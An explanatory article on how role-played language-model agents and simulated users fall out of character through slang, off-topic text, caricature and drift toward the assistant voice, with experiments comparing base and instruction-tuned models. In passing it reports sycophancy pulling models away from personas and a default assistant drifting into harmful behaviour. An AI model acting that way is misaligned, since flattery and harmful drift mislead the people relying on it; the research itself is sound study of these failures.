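# Slang, off-topic content and persona drift in role-played language-model agents

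## What counts as an out-of-character answer

A role-played agent is a language model (a program that produces text by predicting what comes next) instructed to answer as a particular person would. That person, the persona, may be a character from a novel, a customer with a missing parcel or a voter answering a survey. Wang, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models*, expect such an agent to reproduce a character's traits, style of speech and even preferences when making decisions. Agents often fail to do this, and Shin, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Spotting Out-of-Character Behavior*, define the failure broadly, as any deviation from the assigned persona. Many of these deviations are faults of register (the level and manner of language that suits a speaker and a situation), regardless of what the agent asserts.

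### Setting up a persona

The usual way to give a model a role is a persona prompt, a written instruction it receives before the conversation starts. It can be a single line, such as Wang and colleagues' example of telling ChatGPT that it is now a British nobleman and should answer elegantly. Survey simulations often start from a short list of facts. In one condition of *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026), the persona consists only of sex, age, education and income; in another, a model first expands those facts into a biography of 120 to 150 words, with hobbies and a most memorable experience. *Back in Style*, by Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues (2026), gives a more detailed persona for testing customer service, an "Anxious Inquirer" with adjectives (hesitant, repetitive, apologetic), settings for formality and jargon, and sample phrases. Prompts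 may also forbid breaking character. The one in *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers for people, includes the words "Stay fully in character" and an instruction not to announce the role-play.

What counts as out of character depends partly on how much the prompt specifies about the persona. *The Oscars of AI Theater* (Chen, Wang et al., 2024) distinguishes broad personas, which have a few common attributes such as location and gender, from specific characters with a history and relationships. A reader can check a model's portrayal of Hermione Granger against the books, but there is no such reference for "female, 34, college degree", which describes millions of different people.

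Researchers build these agents mainly because people are expensive and hard to schedule. A company testing a customer-service system needs hundreds of conversations with customers, and it wants the same customers back when it tests the next version. A simulated user, a model that plays the human side of a conversation, can take their place. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, argue for simulated students, who can try out tutoring software and give trainee teachers practice, because recruiting enough real students with, for example, a given intensity of ADHD symptoms is rarely feasible. Researchers also use simulated patients to test diagnostic systems. Social scientists have used models as survey respondents, and Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, cite several projects that reproduced known survey and experimental results this way.

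### Base models and assistants

Developers make a chatbot in two stages. They first train a model to predict text across an enormous body of writing, most of it by people. This produces a base model, which will continue a forum argument as readily as a sermon. The second stage, post-training, produces an instruction-tuned model, the kind behind most chatbots. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes post-training as teaching the model to play one character, a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant, through curated conversations and rewards based on human feedback.

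Most simulations also use instruction-tuned models. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, object to this practice because post-training aims at a single consistent "voice", while simulating many people requires many voices. They prefer base models, which they treat as mixtures of many possible speakers, though they concede that these sometimes produce dialogue from the wrong setting altogether. The voice that post-training instils is the assistant's, which is polite, complete and explanatory. An instruction-tuned model with a persona prompt is in effect one character playing another, and the two can conflict. Chen and colleagues give the example of a user who wants the model to play an enemy, a role it plays less well the more helpful it is.

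### One question, five answers

This is a constructed example. The prompt describes a reserved, 70-year-old retired bank manager who speaks formally and volunteers little about himself. An interviewer tells him that his pension will now rise by a fixed two per cent a year instead of following prices, and asks what he thinks. A fitting answer might be:

> "I have read the letter. Two per cent is perfectly adequate in a quiet year, but rather less so in other years. I shall ask the trustees for their figures before I say more."

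He is guarded and a little dry, and he goes to the weak point of the offer as a banker would. Now the same opinion with out-of-place slang:

> "Not gonna lie, two per cent is kinda mid when prices are going mad. I'll hit up the trustees for their figures before I say more, no cap."

He still sees the risk and still means to write to the trustees, so the answer would pass a check of his opinions alone. The fault is stylistic leakage, the use of words or manners of speech that do not belong to the persona. It need not affect the whole answer. Shin and colleagues show an essay by a model playing someone neither extroverted nor introverted, in which the character gushes about friends in some sentences and longs for solitude in others. The average is neutral, so a single score for the whole essay would not show this variation.

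Off-topic content is a different matter:

> "Two per cent is adequate in a quiet year. Preheat the oven to 180 degrees and line a deep tin. I shall ask the trustees for their figures."

Neither the question nor the persona gives any reason for the recipe. The test has to include the persona because people do go off topic. If the manager had recalled a client whose fixed pension lost value in the 1970s, he would have had a good reason to leave the question briefly. Kang and colleagues say a faithful simulation of users should include ambiguous, resistant and off-task turns, so an agent that never goes off topic is also suspect.

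Then the assistant voice:

> "Great question! A change like this can feel overwhelming, and it's important to weigh several factors, including inflation, your other income and your long-term goals. Would you like me to explain how fixed increases work?"

The model has stopped playing the man with the pension and is advising the interviewer instead. This is strictly a kind of stylistic leakage too, but it has a likely cause in post-training and deserves its own name. Lu and colleagues observed a milder version, in which models accepted a role such as lawyer and offered legal advice but still introduced themselves as language models. A model can also take on the wrong role. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulated customer that opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer service agent.

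The last faulty answer is harder to catch:

> "Oh, I can't make head or tail of these letters at my age. In my day you shook a man's hand and that was that. I'll have to wait for my grandson to look it up on the computer, bless him."

This answer keeps only the speaker's age and exaggerates it. He ran a bank and read letters like this one for a living, and the prompt describes him as reserved, but none of that shows. Still, no line contradicts the age in the prompt, and a careless reader might find this the most lifelike of the five answers. Cheng and colleagues define caricature along these lines, as exaggeration of a persona's distinguishing characteristics beyond a meaningful response to the topic. In their example, GPT-4 is asked about computers and electronics, and it discusses them when playing "a person" but talks about identity when playing "a nonbinary person". An answer can have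 the same fault in its wording, as when every sentence contains a regional dialect marker.

Some evidence suggests that current models lean towards this picture of old age. Sojib, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change*, collected 594 short stories from versions of Gemini, GPT and Llama. In stories about older adults, younger characters helped the protagonist about 55% of the time and people of the same age only 8%. Loss and fixed routines recurred. In one story about online banking, an old man's finger hovers over the touchscreen as if a mistake might set off an alarm. Still, 46% of the older protagonists solved the central problem themselves, compared with 57% of the younger ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. These stories were also about "an older adult" with no further description. A prompt that mentions thirty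 years in banking gives a model more detail to use, but the study does not show how much that would help.

A real retired manager might dislike computers. Kang and colleagues stress that a short list of traits leaves most of a person unspecified, so two runs of the same prompt can produce incompatible details without either being an error. A single simulated pensioner who waits for a grandson therefore proves little, but if forty out of fifty do, the answers caricature the group, even if each is plausible on its own.

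### Slang as a relative fault

Slang such as "no cap" is out of character for a bank manager but might be right for his grandson. Konnelly and colleagues describe two personas who each have a failed payment. The anxious one hedges, apologises and wonders whether they used an old card, while the frustrated one blames the "stupid platform" and demands a real person. If the two replies were swapped, both would be out of character, although neither contains a word that is wrong in itself. PersonaGym, an evaluation of role-played agents, tests for this with a criterion called Linguistic Habits. As *MOA* (2025) summarises it, the criterion covers whether the jargon, syntax, tone and speech style are what one would expect of the persona.

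A casual persona that speaks formally is out of character, just like a formal one that uses slang. Konnelly and colleagues found that chat abbreviations such as "lol" and "omg" were missing when the prompt only described a persona, even one who should use them. Leins and colleagues cite interviews in which teachers who had tutored simulated students complained that the students used uniformly complex language, unlike real learners. Caregivers in *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas* (2025) found a persona's answers too elaborate, formal or rehearsed for someone with Down syndrome, and always positive. *PersonaArena* (2026) includes an evaluation comment criticising a practical supermarket owner for discussing tyres in abstract, literary language. These complaints are all about answers that are too polished. Slang from a formal persona is more noticeable, but not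 necessarily more common.

### Three things called drift

The comment on the supermarket owner is headed "Persona/Style Drift", but the complaint is that his voice does not suit him, with no mention of a change. In this use, "drift" means a misfit that may have been there from the first answer. If the bank manager responds to the opening question with a list of factors to consider, the agent never adopted the persona, so it cannot have drifted from it.

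Leins and colleagues instead mean that the model's behaviour moves progressively further from its assigned role. Here the manager begins dry and guarded, and by the fifteenth answer is offering to explain fixed increases. To show this, a researcher needs earlier and later answers from the same conversation, and the earlier ones have to fit the role better.

Some papers also apply the term "persona drift" to models with no assigned role. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) defines it as a model's gradual movement from the personality that its provider specified. Lu and colleagues use it for a default assistant that slips into bizarre or harmful behaviour unlike its usual self. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, study a milder form in programming assistants. A model asked for its favourite programming language in a fresh chat may reply that it has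 no preferences, but after a long coding session it may name Python and give reasons. They define drift as a change in the observable register of the responses, without assuming a lasting self underneath. They also found that the change often appears at the earliest point they measured and does not grow steadily from there, so the definition should not require drift to be gradual.

A model that loses an assigned persona tends to fall back towards the assistant voice, whereas a default assistant that drifts moves away from it. Conflating the two causes confusion because the direction can reverse, so evidence about one cannot simply be treated as evidence about the other. "Persona drift" is a reasonable name for both, since both involve a change in voice during an interaction. A wrong voice in the first answer is better called a failure to adopt the persona.

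### Why the faults matter

A role-played bank manager who says "no cap" is funny in a novelty chatbot, but makes the results of a test unreliable. In the simplest case, given by Leins and colleagues, if a simulated beginner starts answering like an expert, the results of a usability test become meaningless.

Zhou and colleagues had 451 people play the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, an existing test of customer-service agents, and had 31 models play the same customers against the same agent. The simulated customers were too courteous and too forthcoming. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, was polite in 49.0% of its turns, against 15.3% for the people, and only 1.0% of its turns were short, against 29.0%. A real customer would typically ask for help with a return "under Sarah", while a simulator would often supply a full name, an email address, an order number and a date.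 The service agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with human customers and did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching up to 77.8%. Since the tasks and the agent stayed the same, the difference must come from the customers, but the comparison does not separate the effect of their tone from that of the extra information they gave.

Simulated users can make an agent look worse than it is, as well as better. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison on retail tasks and also found that simulated users were more polite than real ones, with politeness in 39.2% of their turns against 19.9%. Among participants in the United States, simulation overestimated the agent's success on moderately difficult tasks but underestimated it on the hardest. The average gap between simulated and real success rates was 11.7 percentage points for speakers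 of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent also succeeded less often with the latter group.

A simulator that makes the test harder is not necessarily more realistic. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, reports that simulators trained on real users' conversations lower the apparent performance of assistants, and interprets the drop as exposing weaknesses that over-cooperative simulators had hidden. Zhou and colleagues also saw lower success with simulators specially trained to imitate people, but attributed this to those models' poor grasp of complicated role-play instructions. A simulator can also seem convincing and still make the test unreliable. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026), simulated users gave one agent more favourable feedback than its rivals, which changed the agents' scores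 and ranks. Four existing suites for evaluating simulators all failed to detect the problem.

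## Theories of why a model loses a voice

Most of the text a base model learns from doesn't identify its author, so to predict the next word well, the model has to infer from the words so far what sort of person is writing. Some theories attribute out-of-character answers to this inference. Others attribute them to post-training, to how the model weighs earlier text, or to what happens when two models talk to each other. Several of these causes could operate at once, but the theories differ on when a model should lose a voice and what should replace it.

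### A mixture of writers

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) demonstrated the inference on a toy encyclopedia. A third of the encyclopedia's authors believed one set of statements, a third believed a different set, and the rest believed everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article had a single, unnamed author. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles and had it write new ones. About 31% of the new articles fitted the first kind of author, 33% the second, and 36% only the third. Nobody told the network that the authors differed, but a simple classifier reading its internal state halfway through an article could identify the author type with 98% accuracy. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2021) supports the idea with a proof, for a simplified kind of training text, of when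 a model will infer a hidden theme from the examples in its prompt and continue accordingly.

Kang and colleagues write the same idea as a formula for dialogue:

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

Here u is the next utterance, c is the context (the persona prompt and the conversation so far), and z is the unstated speaker, including the speaker's mood, beliefs and goals. The term p(z | c) is the probability of each possible speaker given the context, and p(u | c, z) is the probability that this speaker would say u next. The integral sums over all possible speakers. Drawing an utterance from the formula means picking a plausible speaker at random and then picking something that speaker might say. Kang and colleagues argue that a base model comes close to this mixture if its training text is representative.

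One theory is that role play is a form of prediction. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) compares the model to an improviser rather than an actor who has studied a part in advance. In a game of 20 questions, for example, a chatbot that agrees to think of an object does not settle on one. It gives answers that are consistent with its earlier answers, and if the player regenerates the final reveal, it may name a different object that also fits. Similarly, a model playing a bank manager never settles on one particular character. It starts from a brief description, which the conversation then extends or overwrites.

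A short description fits many possible speakers. "A reserved, 70-year-old retired bank manager who speaks formally" could be a widower who writes letters to the newspaper or a man who texts his grandchildren all day. It could even be a teenager pretending to be a bank manager on a forum, since people do write such posts and some end up in the training text. Kang and colleagues point out that only the context stores the details a model invents along the way. A researcher who wants the next answer to agree with those details has to add them to the context. Alternatively, a long life story at the start narrows the range of speakers to roughly one person.

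### How one slip leads to another

In a constructed example with only two possible speakers, the integral becomes a sum. Suppose the context gives 95% to a reserved speaker and 5% to a casual forum writer. At some point in the answer, the reserved speaker would write "kinda" with probability 0.001 and the casual one with probability 0.05. The model's probability of producing the word is then

0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.00095 + 0.0025 = 0.00345

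or about one in 290. If the word does appear, it becomes part of the context, and the probabilities of the two speakers change. The casual writer contributed 0.0025 of the 0.00345, so the casual share rises from 5% to about 72%. At the next opportunity the probability of "kinda" is about 3.7%, more than ten times what it was. A second slip would take the casual share to 99%.

Recovery is slow if this word is the only evidence. About 78 more opportunities to use the word would have to pass without it before the probability of the reserved speaker returned to 95%. In a real answer, an "I shall" or a dry remark would also count as evidence and speed up the recovery.

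When "kinda" does not appear, which is more than 99% of the time, the casual share falls slightly, from 5% to about 4.8%. Averaged over both outcomes, it stays at exactly 5%, so an ideal mixture that continues its own text does not drift on average. A few conversations shift to the casual voice, while the others become slightly less likely to do so. A steady average drift toward the casual voice across many conversations would need another cause.

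Real models do seem to update in roughly this way, though more slowly. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) filled the context of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with up to 128 yes-or-no answers typical of a persona such as a psychopath, a narcissist or a moral nihilist. They then measured how likely the model was to answer a new question as that persona would. Its behaviour changed slowly at first, then rapidly around the point where both answers were equally likely, and then levelled off. A formula of the same type as the bank manager's, fitted to part of the data, predicted the rest with a correlation of 0.98. To get this fit, however, they had to assume that doubling the number of examples less than doubles their effect. The researchers also supplied the examples themselves, and a model's own stray word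 may not carry the same weight as dozens of consistent answers.

### The pull of the assistant

Shanahan and colleagues limited their argument to base models and said it was unclear how well the argument would hold after further training. Kang and colleagues argue that much of it does not. In their account, post-training aims for a single voice, so the part of z that represents personality becomes largely independent of the context c. The context can still determine what the speaker wants, but the speaker sounds like the assistant whatever the persona prompt contains.

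Post-training should make slang rarer and make one slip less likely to lead to more. If it cut the casual writer's share from 5% to 0.01%, the same slip would raise that share only to about 0.5%. The assistant's share would be large from the start, and every phrase like "it's important to weigh several factors" would increase it. A simulated bank manager who slips should therefore start to explain and advise rather than say "no cap", unless post-training happened to reward slang in some other setting and the habit spread.

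Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, a post from the AI company Anthropic, discuss a similar view, in which post-training works like the update above: each training example is evidence about what sort of character the assistant is, and characters who would have given that answer gain weight. They consider this somewhat too strong, partly because the assistant's preferences also appear where the assistant is not speaking. In one experiment they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user was about to toss a coin to choose the assistant's task. Heads meant a probability exercise and tails meant planning to poison a city's water supply. The model completed the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 such pairings it consistently favoured the task that the assistant preferred, while its base model usually gave the two sides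 about even odds.

Marks and colleagues suggest "persona leakage" as one explanation, in which the assistant's traits become more likely to appear in everything the model writes, or in every persona it plays. If so, simulated users could also take on the assistant's voice, since they are personas too. But the experiment was about preferences, and a model could carry over the assistant's preferences without its manner of speech.

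Other evidence suggests that the narrowing is incomplete. When Marks and colleagues left out the usual chat formatting and asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats, it produced the technical data of a programming notebook, much as a base model might. Bigelow and colleagues also got their psychopathic answers from an instruction-tuned model. Other voices are still available after post-training, and how firmly the assistant dominates seems to depend on the setting.

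The notebook also suggests a source of off-topic content, since the unstated z can include the kind of document as well as the speaker. Marks and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 replied with program code when given only the word "prompt" in curly brackets, apparently because that string is common in scripts. Similarly, a recipe could appear in the middle of a pension interview because the model is continuing the wrong kind of document. This would be more likely when the context is short or oddly formatted, and it has little to do with the assistant voice.

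*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* summarises an argument by the blogger nostalgebraist that post-training leaves the assistant an underspecified fictional character, which the model fills in with patterns from pre-training and post-training. With no human partner, the character settles into whatever mode training reinforced most. Leins and colleagues write that sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree and please, may draw the model away from personas that depart from socially expected behaviour. If so, a rude or stubborn customer would be harder to sustain than an agreeable one.

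### Fading attention to the prompt

*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposed an influential explanation, that the persona prompt loses its effect as a conversation grows because it receives less of the model's attention. Most language models are transformers, neural networks that produce each new word by combining information from all the earlier ones. Attention is the weight each earlier word gets in this combination, and the weights add up to one. On this account, the prompt's share of the total shrinks as the conversation adds more text.

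The researchers first measured the drift. They had two copies of Meta's LLaMA2-chat-70B talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own instruction, such as to always reply in French or to respond with lots of joy. To test an agent at a given round, they replaced its partner's message with a set question and used a short program to score the answer from 0 to 1. Over 200 conversations, the agent gradually stopped following its own instruction and began to follow its partner's. Only one of the five categories of instruction concerned the agent's character, while the others covered languages, answer formats, multiple-choice responses and facts to remember. Most of this drift was therefore not persona drift in the narrow sense.

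Li and colleagues measured attention in a smaller model, LLaMA2-7B, and showed the result for one of its many attention heads (the components that calculate attention weights) over 12 conversations. The prompt's share of attention stayed almost level while the agent was writing and dropped sharply from one of its turns to the next. If the model had spread its attention evenly over the growing text, the prompt's share would have shrunk with every word.

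Li and colleagues explain this pattern geometrically. A model represents each word as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the words of the prompt lie within a narrow cone in that space. They prove that, in a simplified transformer, the words the model adds stay approximately within the same cone. A partner's words can lie anywhere, so they widen the cone and the prompt fills less of it. The proof that the cone widens assumes that the partner's words point in random directions, but Li and colleagues note that the words in real messages do not.

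Their proposed fix, split-softmax, directly increases the prompt's share of attention. If π is the total attention on the prompt at a given moment, the method replaces it with π^k, where k is a number between 0 and 1. It multiplies each weight on the prompt by π^k / π and every other weight by (1 − π^k) / (1 − π), so the weights still add up to one. Setting k to 1 changes nothing, and a smaller k gives the prompt more attention. For example, if the prompt had 4% of the attention, setting k to 0.5 would give it 20%.

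Li and colleagues compared split-softmax with two alternatives on LLaMA2-chat-70B. One repeats the prompt before the partner's messages, and the other, classifier-free guidance, predicts the next word with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference. Applying any of the three methods more strongly lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test, so a fair comparison looks at settings with an equal drop in score. For a given drop, split-softmax kept the model following the instruction as well as the alternatives or better. At one matched setting, it did better than repetition early in the conversation and worse later. Classifier-free guidance was very effective in the first round, but the effect did not last. The comparison used only five instructions, one from each category.

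Li and colleagues observed attention and obedience falling together, but acknowledge that this does not show that one causes the other. The partial success of split-softmax is only limited evidence of a causal link, because giving the prompt more attention should strengthen a persona even if its decline is caused by the partner's influence or a tendency to revert to the assistant voice.

Leins and colleagues still cited attention decay in 2026, alongside a related proposal that transformers lack executive control, the ability to focus harder on a task as competing material accumulates. Neither can explain all drift. Lu and colleagues studied default assistants with no system prompt, so the models had no prompt to neglect. They still moved away from the assistant persona in therapy and philosophy conversations, but stayed within its usual range in coding and writing conversations of several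 turns. At least for this kind of drift, a conversation's subject matters as well as its length.

### When two models talk

In many simulations a model also plays the other speaker. *SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026), which presents a system for generating such dialogues, gives an example of echoing, in which one agent takes over the role or manner of the other. A simulated client feels overwhelmed by financial planning and asks an adviser how to simplify it. The adviser suggests starting with goals and monthly savings, and the client replies, "Have you thought about creating a budget first?" Ten turns later the client tells the adviser "I'm here for you", and the adviser thanks the client.

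Luo and Laban propose three causes, one of which is how the transcript is labelled. A chat model learns in post-training what a user's message looks like and how an assistant should respond to it. If two models share one transcript with fixed labels, the labels can be wrong for one of them. The model playing the client may then treat the adviser's lines as its own and carry on giving advice.

They also blame post-training, but their reason is more specific than the one Kang and colleagues give. Post-training gives models little practice at being a user, someone who asks, pushes back and keeps needing help. The adviser's replies then fill the client's context with examples of how an assistant talks, and the client adapts to them.

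The remaining proposal is a feedback loop, in which each agent's output becomes part of the other's context. If the client once gives advice, the adviser may treat that as the norm for this conversation and respond in kind, which makes further advice from the client more likely. The loop adds a cause of drift that the ideal mixture lacks, since the mixture's average stays constant only while the model continues its own text, and here half of the text comes from the other agent. If the client's model does not keep the two speakers apart, every helpful paragraph from the adviser counts as evidence that the client is helpful too. Li and colleagues found that agents began to follow their partner's instruction, which fits this explanation, since an agent that had merely lost its own prompt would have no reason to take up its partner's.

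To counter echoing, Luo and Laban relabel the transcript for each agent, so that its own lines appear as "self" and the other agent's as "partner". Their human annotators found no echoing after this change. This result is compatible with all three causes, because Luo and Laban expect relabelling not only to fix the labels but also to weaken the feedback loop and remove some of the cues for the assistant voice.

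### Predictions about timing and direction

The theories differ most clearly in when they expect a voice to change and what they expect to hear next.

| Proposed cause | When the persona should fail | What should replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of writers | At any point, often abruptly after a slip, while most conversations hold | Any voice that the context leaves possible, including a slangy one |
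| Post-training | Possibly in the first answer, and more often as assistant-like text accumulates | The assistant voice |
| Fading attention | After several turns by the partner, and hardly at all within one long answer | Whatever the model would write without the prompt |
| Misleading role labels | As soon as there is a transcript to misread | The partner's role |
| Feedback between agents | Increasingly as the conversation goes on, once one agent has slipped | A manner that both agents share |

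Some observations would separate these predictions better than others. Fading attention cannot explain an assistant-like reply to the opening question, because almost no other text is competing with the prompt yet. For an instruction-tuned model in a long conversation, though, fading attention and post-training both predict a return to the assistant voice, so the direction of the drift alone will not distinguish them. A long monologue, such as an uninterrupted diary by the bank manager, would help. Attention to the prompt should hold steady without a partner's text to widen the cone, but a chance slip could still lead to others.

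Another test is to change how the conversation partner writes. If an interviewer uses slang with a model playing a bank manager and the model gradually picks it up, that suggests the partner is influencing its voice, since post-training alone would make it sound like an assistant whoever was asking. Giving the same persona to a base model and to its instruction-tuned version would show whether the assistant voice comes from post-training.

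It is hard to test whether models lose a voice suddenly or gradually, because averages can hide abrupt changes. If a hundred simulated managers each switch voice suddenly, but at different turns, their average score falls as smoothly as if all hundred had changed gradually. A study has to follow individual conversations to tell the two apart.

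## Comparing base models with their assistant versions

Kang and colleagues tested the effect of post-training by giving the same conversations to base models and their instruction-tuned versions. The two models in each pair differ mainly in post-training. They used seven pairs from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families and reported full scores for six.

The conversations came from five collections. One contains Reddit threads, while WildChat and LMSYS-Chat contain real people's chats with language models. In MultiWOZ, people book restaurants and look for things to see in Cambridge, and in DialOp, one person plans a day out with another's help. Kang and colleagues picked 4,185 turns written by people, gave each model the conversation preceding each turn, and had it write that turn eight times.

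### Closeness to human replies

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. The model reads one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. For a text of T tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(token | everything before it))

Suppose a reply has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The perplexity is 4, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

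Kang and colleagues calculated each model's perplexity on people's replies and on its own. A model that had learned exactly how people reply would score about the same on both.

Perplexity works token by token, so they also used MAUVE, which compares two whole sets of texts. A separate model turns each reply into a list of numbers, with similar replies close together, and an algorithm sorts the replies into clusters. If people's replies and the tested model's fall into the clusters in the same proportions, the score is 1. The score drops when the tested model misses kinds of reply that people give or produces kinds that people rarely give, so a simulated customer that always wrote the same sentence would score badly, even if that sentence sounded perfectly human.

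These are the Reddit results for the larger models. The last column, the Vendi score, estimates how many of the eight replies to the same context differ in meaning.

| Model | Perplexity, people's replies | Perplexity, own replies | MAUVE | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B, base | 10.7 | 17.2 | 0.97 | 6.2 |
| Mistral-24B, tuned | 13.4 | 10.4 | 0.90 | 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, base | 12.9 | 16.5 | 0.97 | 6.4 |
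| Qwen2.5-14B, tuned | 32.2 | 2.8 | 0.77 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, base | 13.3 | 21.2 | 0.96 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3-14B, tuned | 86.0 | 3.3 | 0.78 | 3.3 |

The tuned Qwen models could predict their own replies almost word for word but were bad at predicting people's replies. The effect was much smaller for Mistral, so the damage depends on how the developer did the post-training.

Kang and colleagues describe the base models' perplexity as nearly equal on their own replies and on people's, but the models' own replies were usually harder to predict. On WildChat, the Mistral base model's perplexity was 9.0 on its own replies and 3.6 on people's. Occasional nonsense from the model could cause such a gap, but so could long, repetitive passages that people paste into a chatbot, so the gap does not measure how often the model makes errors.

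On MAUVE, the larger base models scored between 0.95 and 0.97 on Reddit, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat, while their tuned versions scored between 0.50 and 0.90. The base models scored much lower on the two collections in which the speaker has a list of goals, with 0.67 to 0.71 on MultiWOZ and 0.56 to 0.64 on DialOp. On MultiWOZ, the tuned Qwen2.5-14B scored slightly higher than its base version.

MAUVE may also be a poor test of register. Kang and colleagues, discussing how to tell simulated people from real ones, warn that numerical representations of meaning tend to capture what someone asserts but leave out the emotional and cultural side of how they say it. MAUVE depends on such a representation, so a bank manager who calls his pension rise "kinda mid" could land in the same cluster as one who calls it barely adequate. Perplexity is more sensitive to register because it depends on the exact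 words.

### What the speaker does with a turn

A reply can also differ from a person's in what it does in the conversation. Kang and colleagues used a program to label each MultiWOZ turn with the acts it performs, such as requesting, informing or thanking, and compared how often people and models produced each sequence of acts. The Jensen-Shannon divergence they used is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for completely different ones. For sequences of three turns, the Mistral-24B base model scored 0.330 and its tuned version 0.346. The gap was larger for Qwen3-14B (0.331 base, 0.389 tuned), while the tuned Qwen2.5-14B scored slightly lower than its base version (0.321 against 0.325). For single turns, three of the four tuned Qwen models were closer to people than their base versions. The labelling program agreed fully with the human annotation on only 88.6% of real turns, so differences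 of one or two hundredths mean little.

The result is clearer in DialOp. In one conversation, the person planning a trip has ten private preferences, including outdoor seating because of COVID, and the helper begins by asking how they are. The human participant and the base model both say they are well and thank the helper. The tuned model says it is well and immediately asks for COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating. Tuned models averaged 2.8 to 6.6 preferences per turn, compared with 0.9 to 1.2 for base models and 0.9 for people. Kang and colleagues note that tuned models tended to copy the wording of their instructions, which makes preferences easier to spot and inflates the count. Even so, the result fits Zhou and colleagues' observation that airline and retail customers were too forthcoming.

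Diversity fell after post-training in nearly every comparison. On DialOp, the tuned Qwen3-14B produced the equivalent of 2.4 different replies out of eight, compared with 6.4 for its base version. On WildChat, however, the tuned Mistral-24B varied its wording more than its base version did, though not its meaning. Low diversity matters most when a researcher simulates a population, because near-identical answers reduce that population to a caricature.

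### Stray text and forgotten aims

Kang and colleagues concede that base models occasionally give replies that belong to a different setting and may lose track of the speaker's aims over long contexts. They do not report how often either happens, and they do not count uses of slang.

The paper's appendix prints one example from each collection, and none of the Mistral-24B base model's replies is wildly off topic. The oddest comes from WildChat, where a person has asked the chatbot whether it is ChatGPT-4 and the base model continues as that person with "How can we make you the me?" In a Reddit thread about a shooting game, it writes a casual line with missing apostrophes about being disappointed at not playing better. The thread is also informal, so this is not stylistic leakage. In these examples, the tuned model most clearly loses track of the conversation. Playing a diner, it asks whether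 the restaurant can take large groups after the booking system has already reserved a table for eight.

*User Simulation via Language Models* (Kang, 2026), a doctoral dissertation by the paper's first author, shows worse failures. Base models of 24 to 70 billion parameters answered a series of open questions about their lives to produce long biographies for simulated survey respondents. When asked for its life story, one model drifted into a list of sound credits, including one for hurdy-gurdy music. Another described a neighbourhood in New Orleans, then produced web-page code for line breaks and began addressing the reader as "you". Kang also describes a speaker born and raised in California who later claims to have always lived in another state.

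The sound credits and the code, like the recipe in the pension interview, suggest that the model was continuing the wrong kind of document, in this case a web page containing an interview. Kang writes that models add such material "frequently" but gives no rate.

None of this shows whether base models use out-of-place slang more than tuned models do. Base models reproduce a wider range of human writing, including slang, but slang belongs in a Reddit thread. To test for out-of-place slang, a study would need to have both kinds of model play a formal speaker and count the informal words each uses.

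### Letting a tuned model choose

Kang and colleagues propose correcting the faults with what they call a tandem model. The base model writes several candidate replies, and an instruction-tuned model picks one. The tuned model is not allowed to change any words, so it cannot put the reply into its assistant voice.

In one of the two versions, the selecting model first writes a plan of what the speaker believes, wants and intends, then scores the candidates against it. In the other, the model checks the candidates in order and picks the first that meets every criterion on a list.

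In a constructed example, the interviewer has asked the retired bank manager about the fixed two per cent rise. The criteria are that the reply answers the question, suits a reserved and formal man, and contains nothing stray. The base model offers:

1. "lol two per cent, they've done us there"
2. "It will do for now. Photograph courtesy of the county archive."
3. "Adequate this year. I shall want the trustees' figures before I say more."
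4. "I welcome it. One likes to know where one stands."

The selecting model rejects the first reply for its slang and the second for the photo credit, since it cannot delete the credit and keep the good sentence before it. It then takes the third, although the fourth would also pass. The version that scores every candidate might choose either, so the selecting model's preferences have more influence. If that model favours agreeable answers, as a tuned model might, the manager will welcome his pension rise more often than he should.

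The four candidates share a context, so once the manager has said "kinda" and "no cap" in earlier answers, all four may be casual. The instructions for the second version forbid rejecting the whole list. If each candidate instead had an independent 30% chance of being faulty, all four would be faulty only 0.8% of the time.

The tandem, in which a base model proposes replies and the tuned Qwen3-14B selects among them, scored 0.92 to 0.97 on MAUVE for Reddit, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat, close to the base models alone. With Mistral-24B proposing the replies, the tandem's sequences of conversational acts were also the closest to people's, at 0.280 for three turns. When the tuned Qwen3-14B both proposed and selected, the MAUVE score on Reddit was only 0.73, so most of the benefit comes from the base model's proposals.

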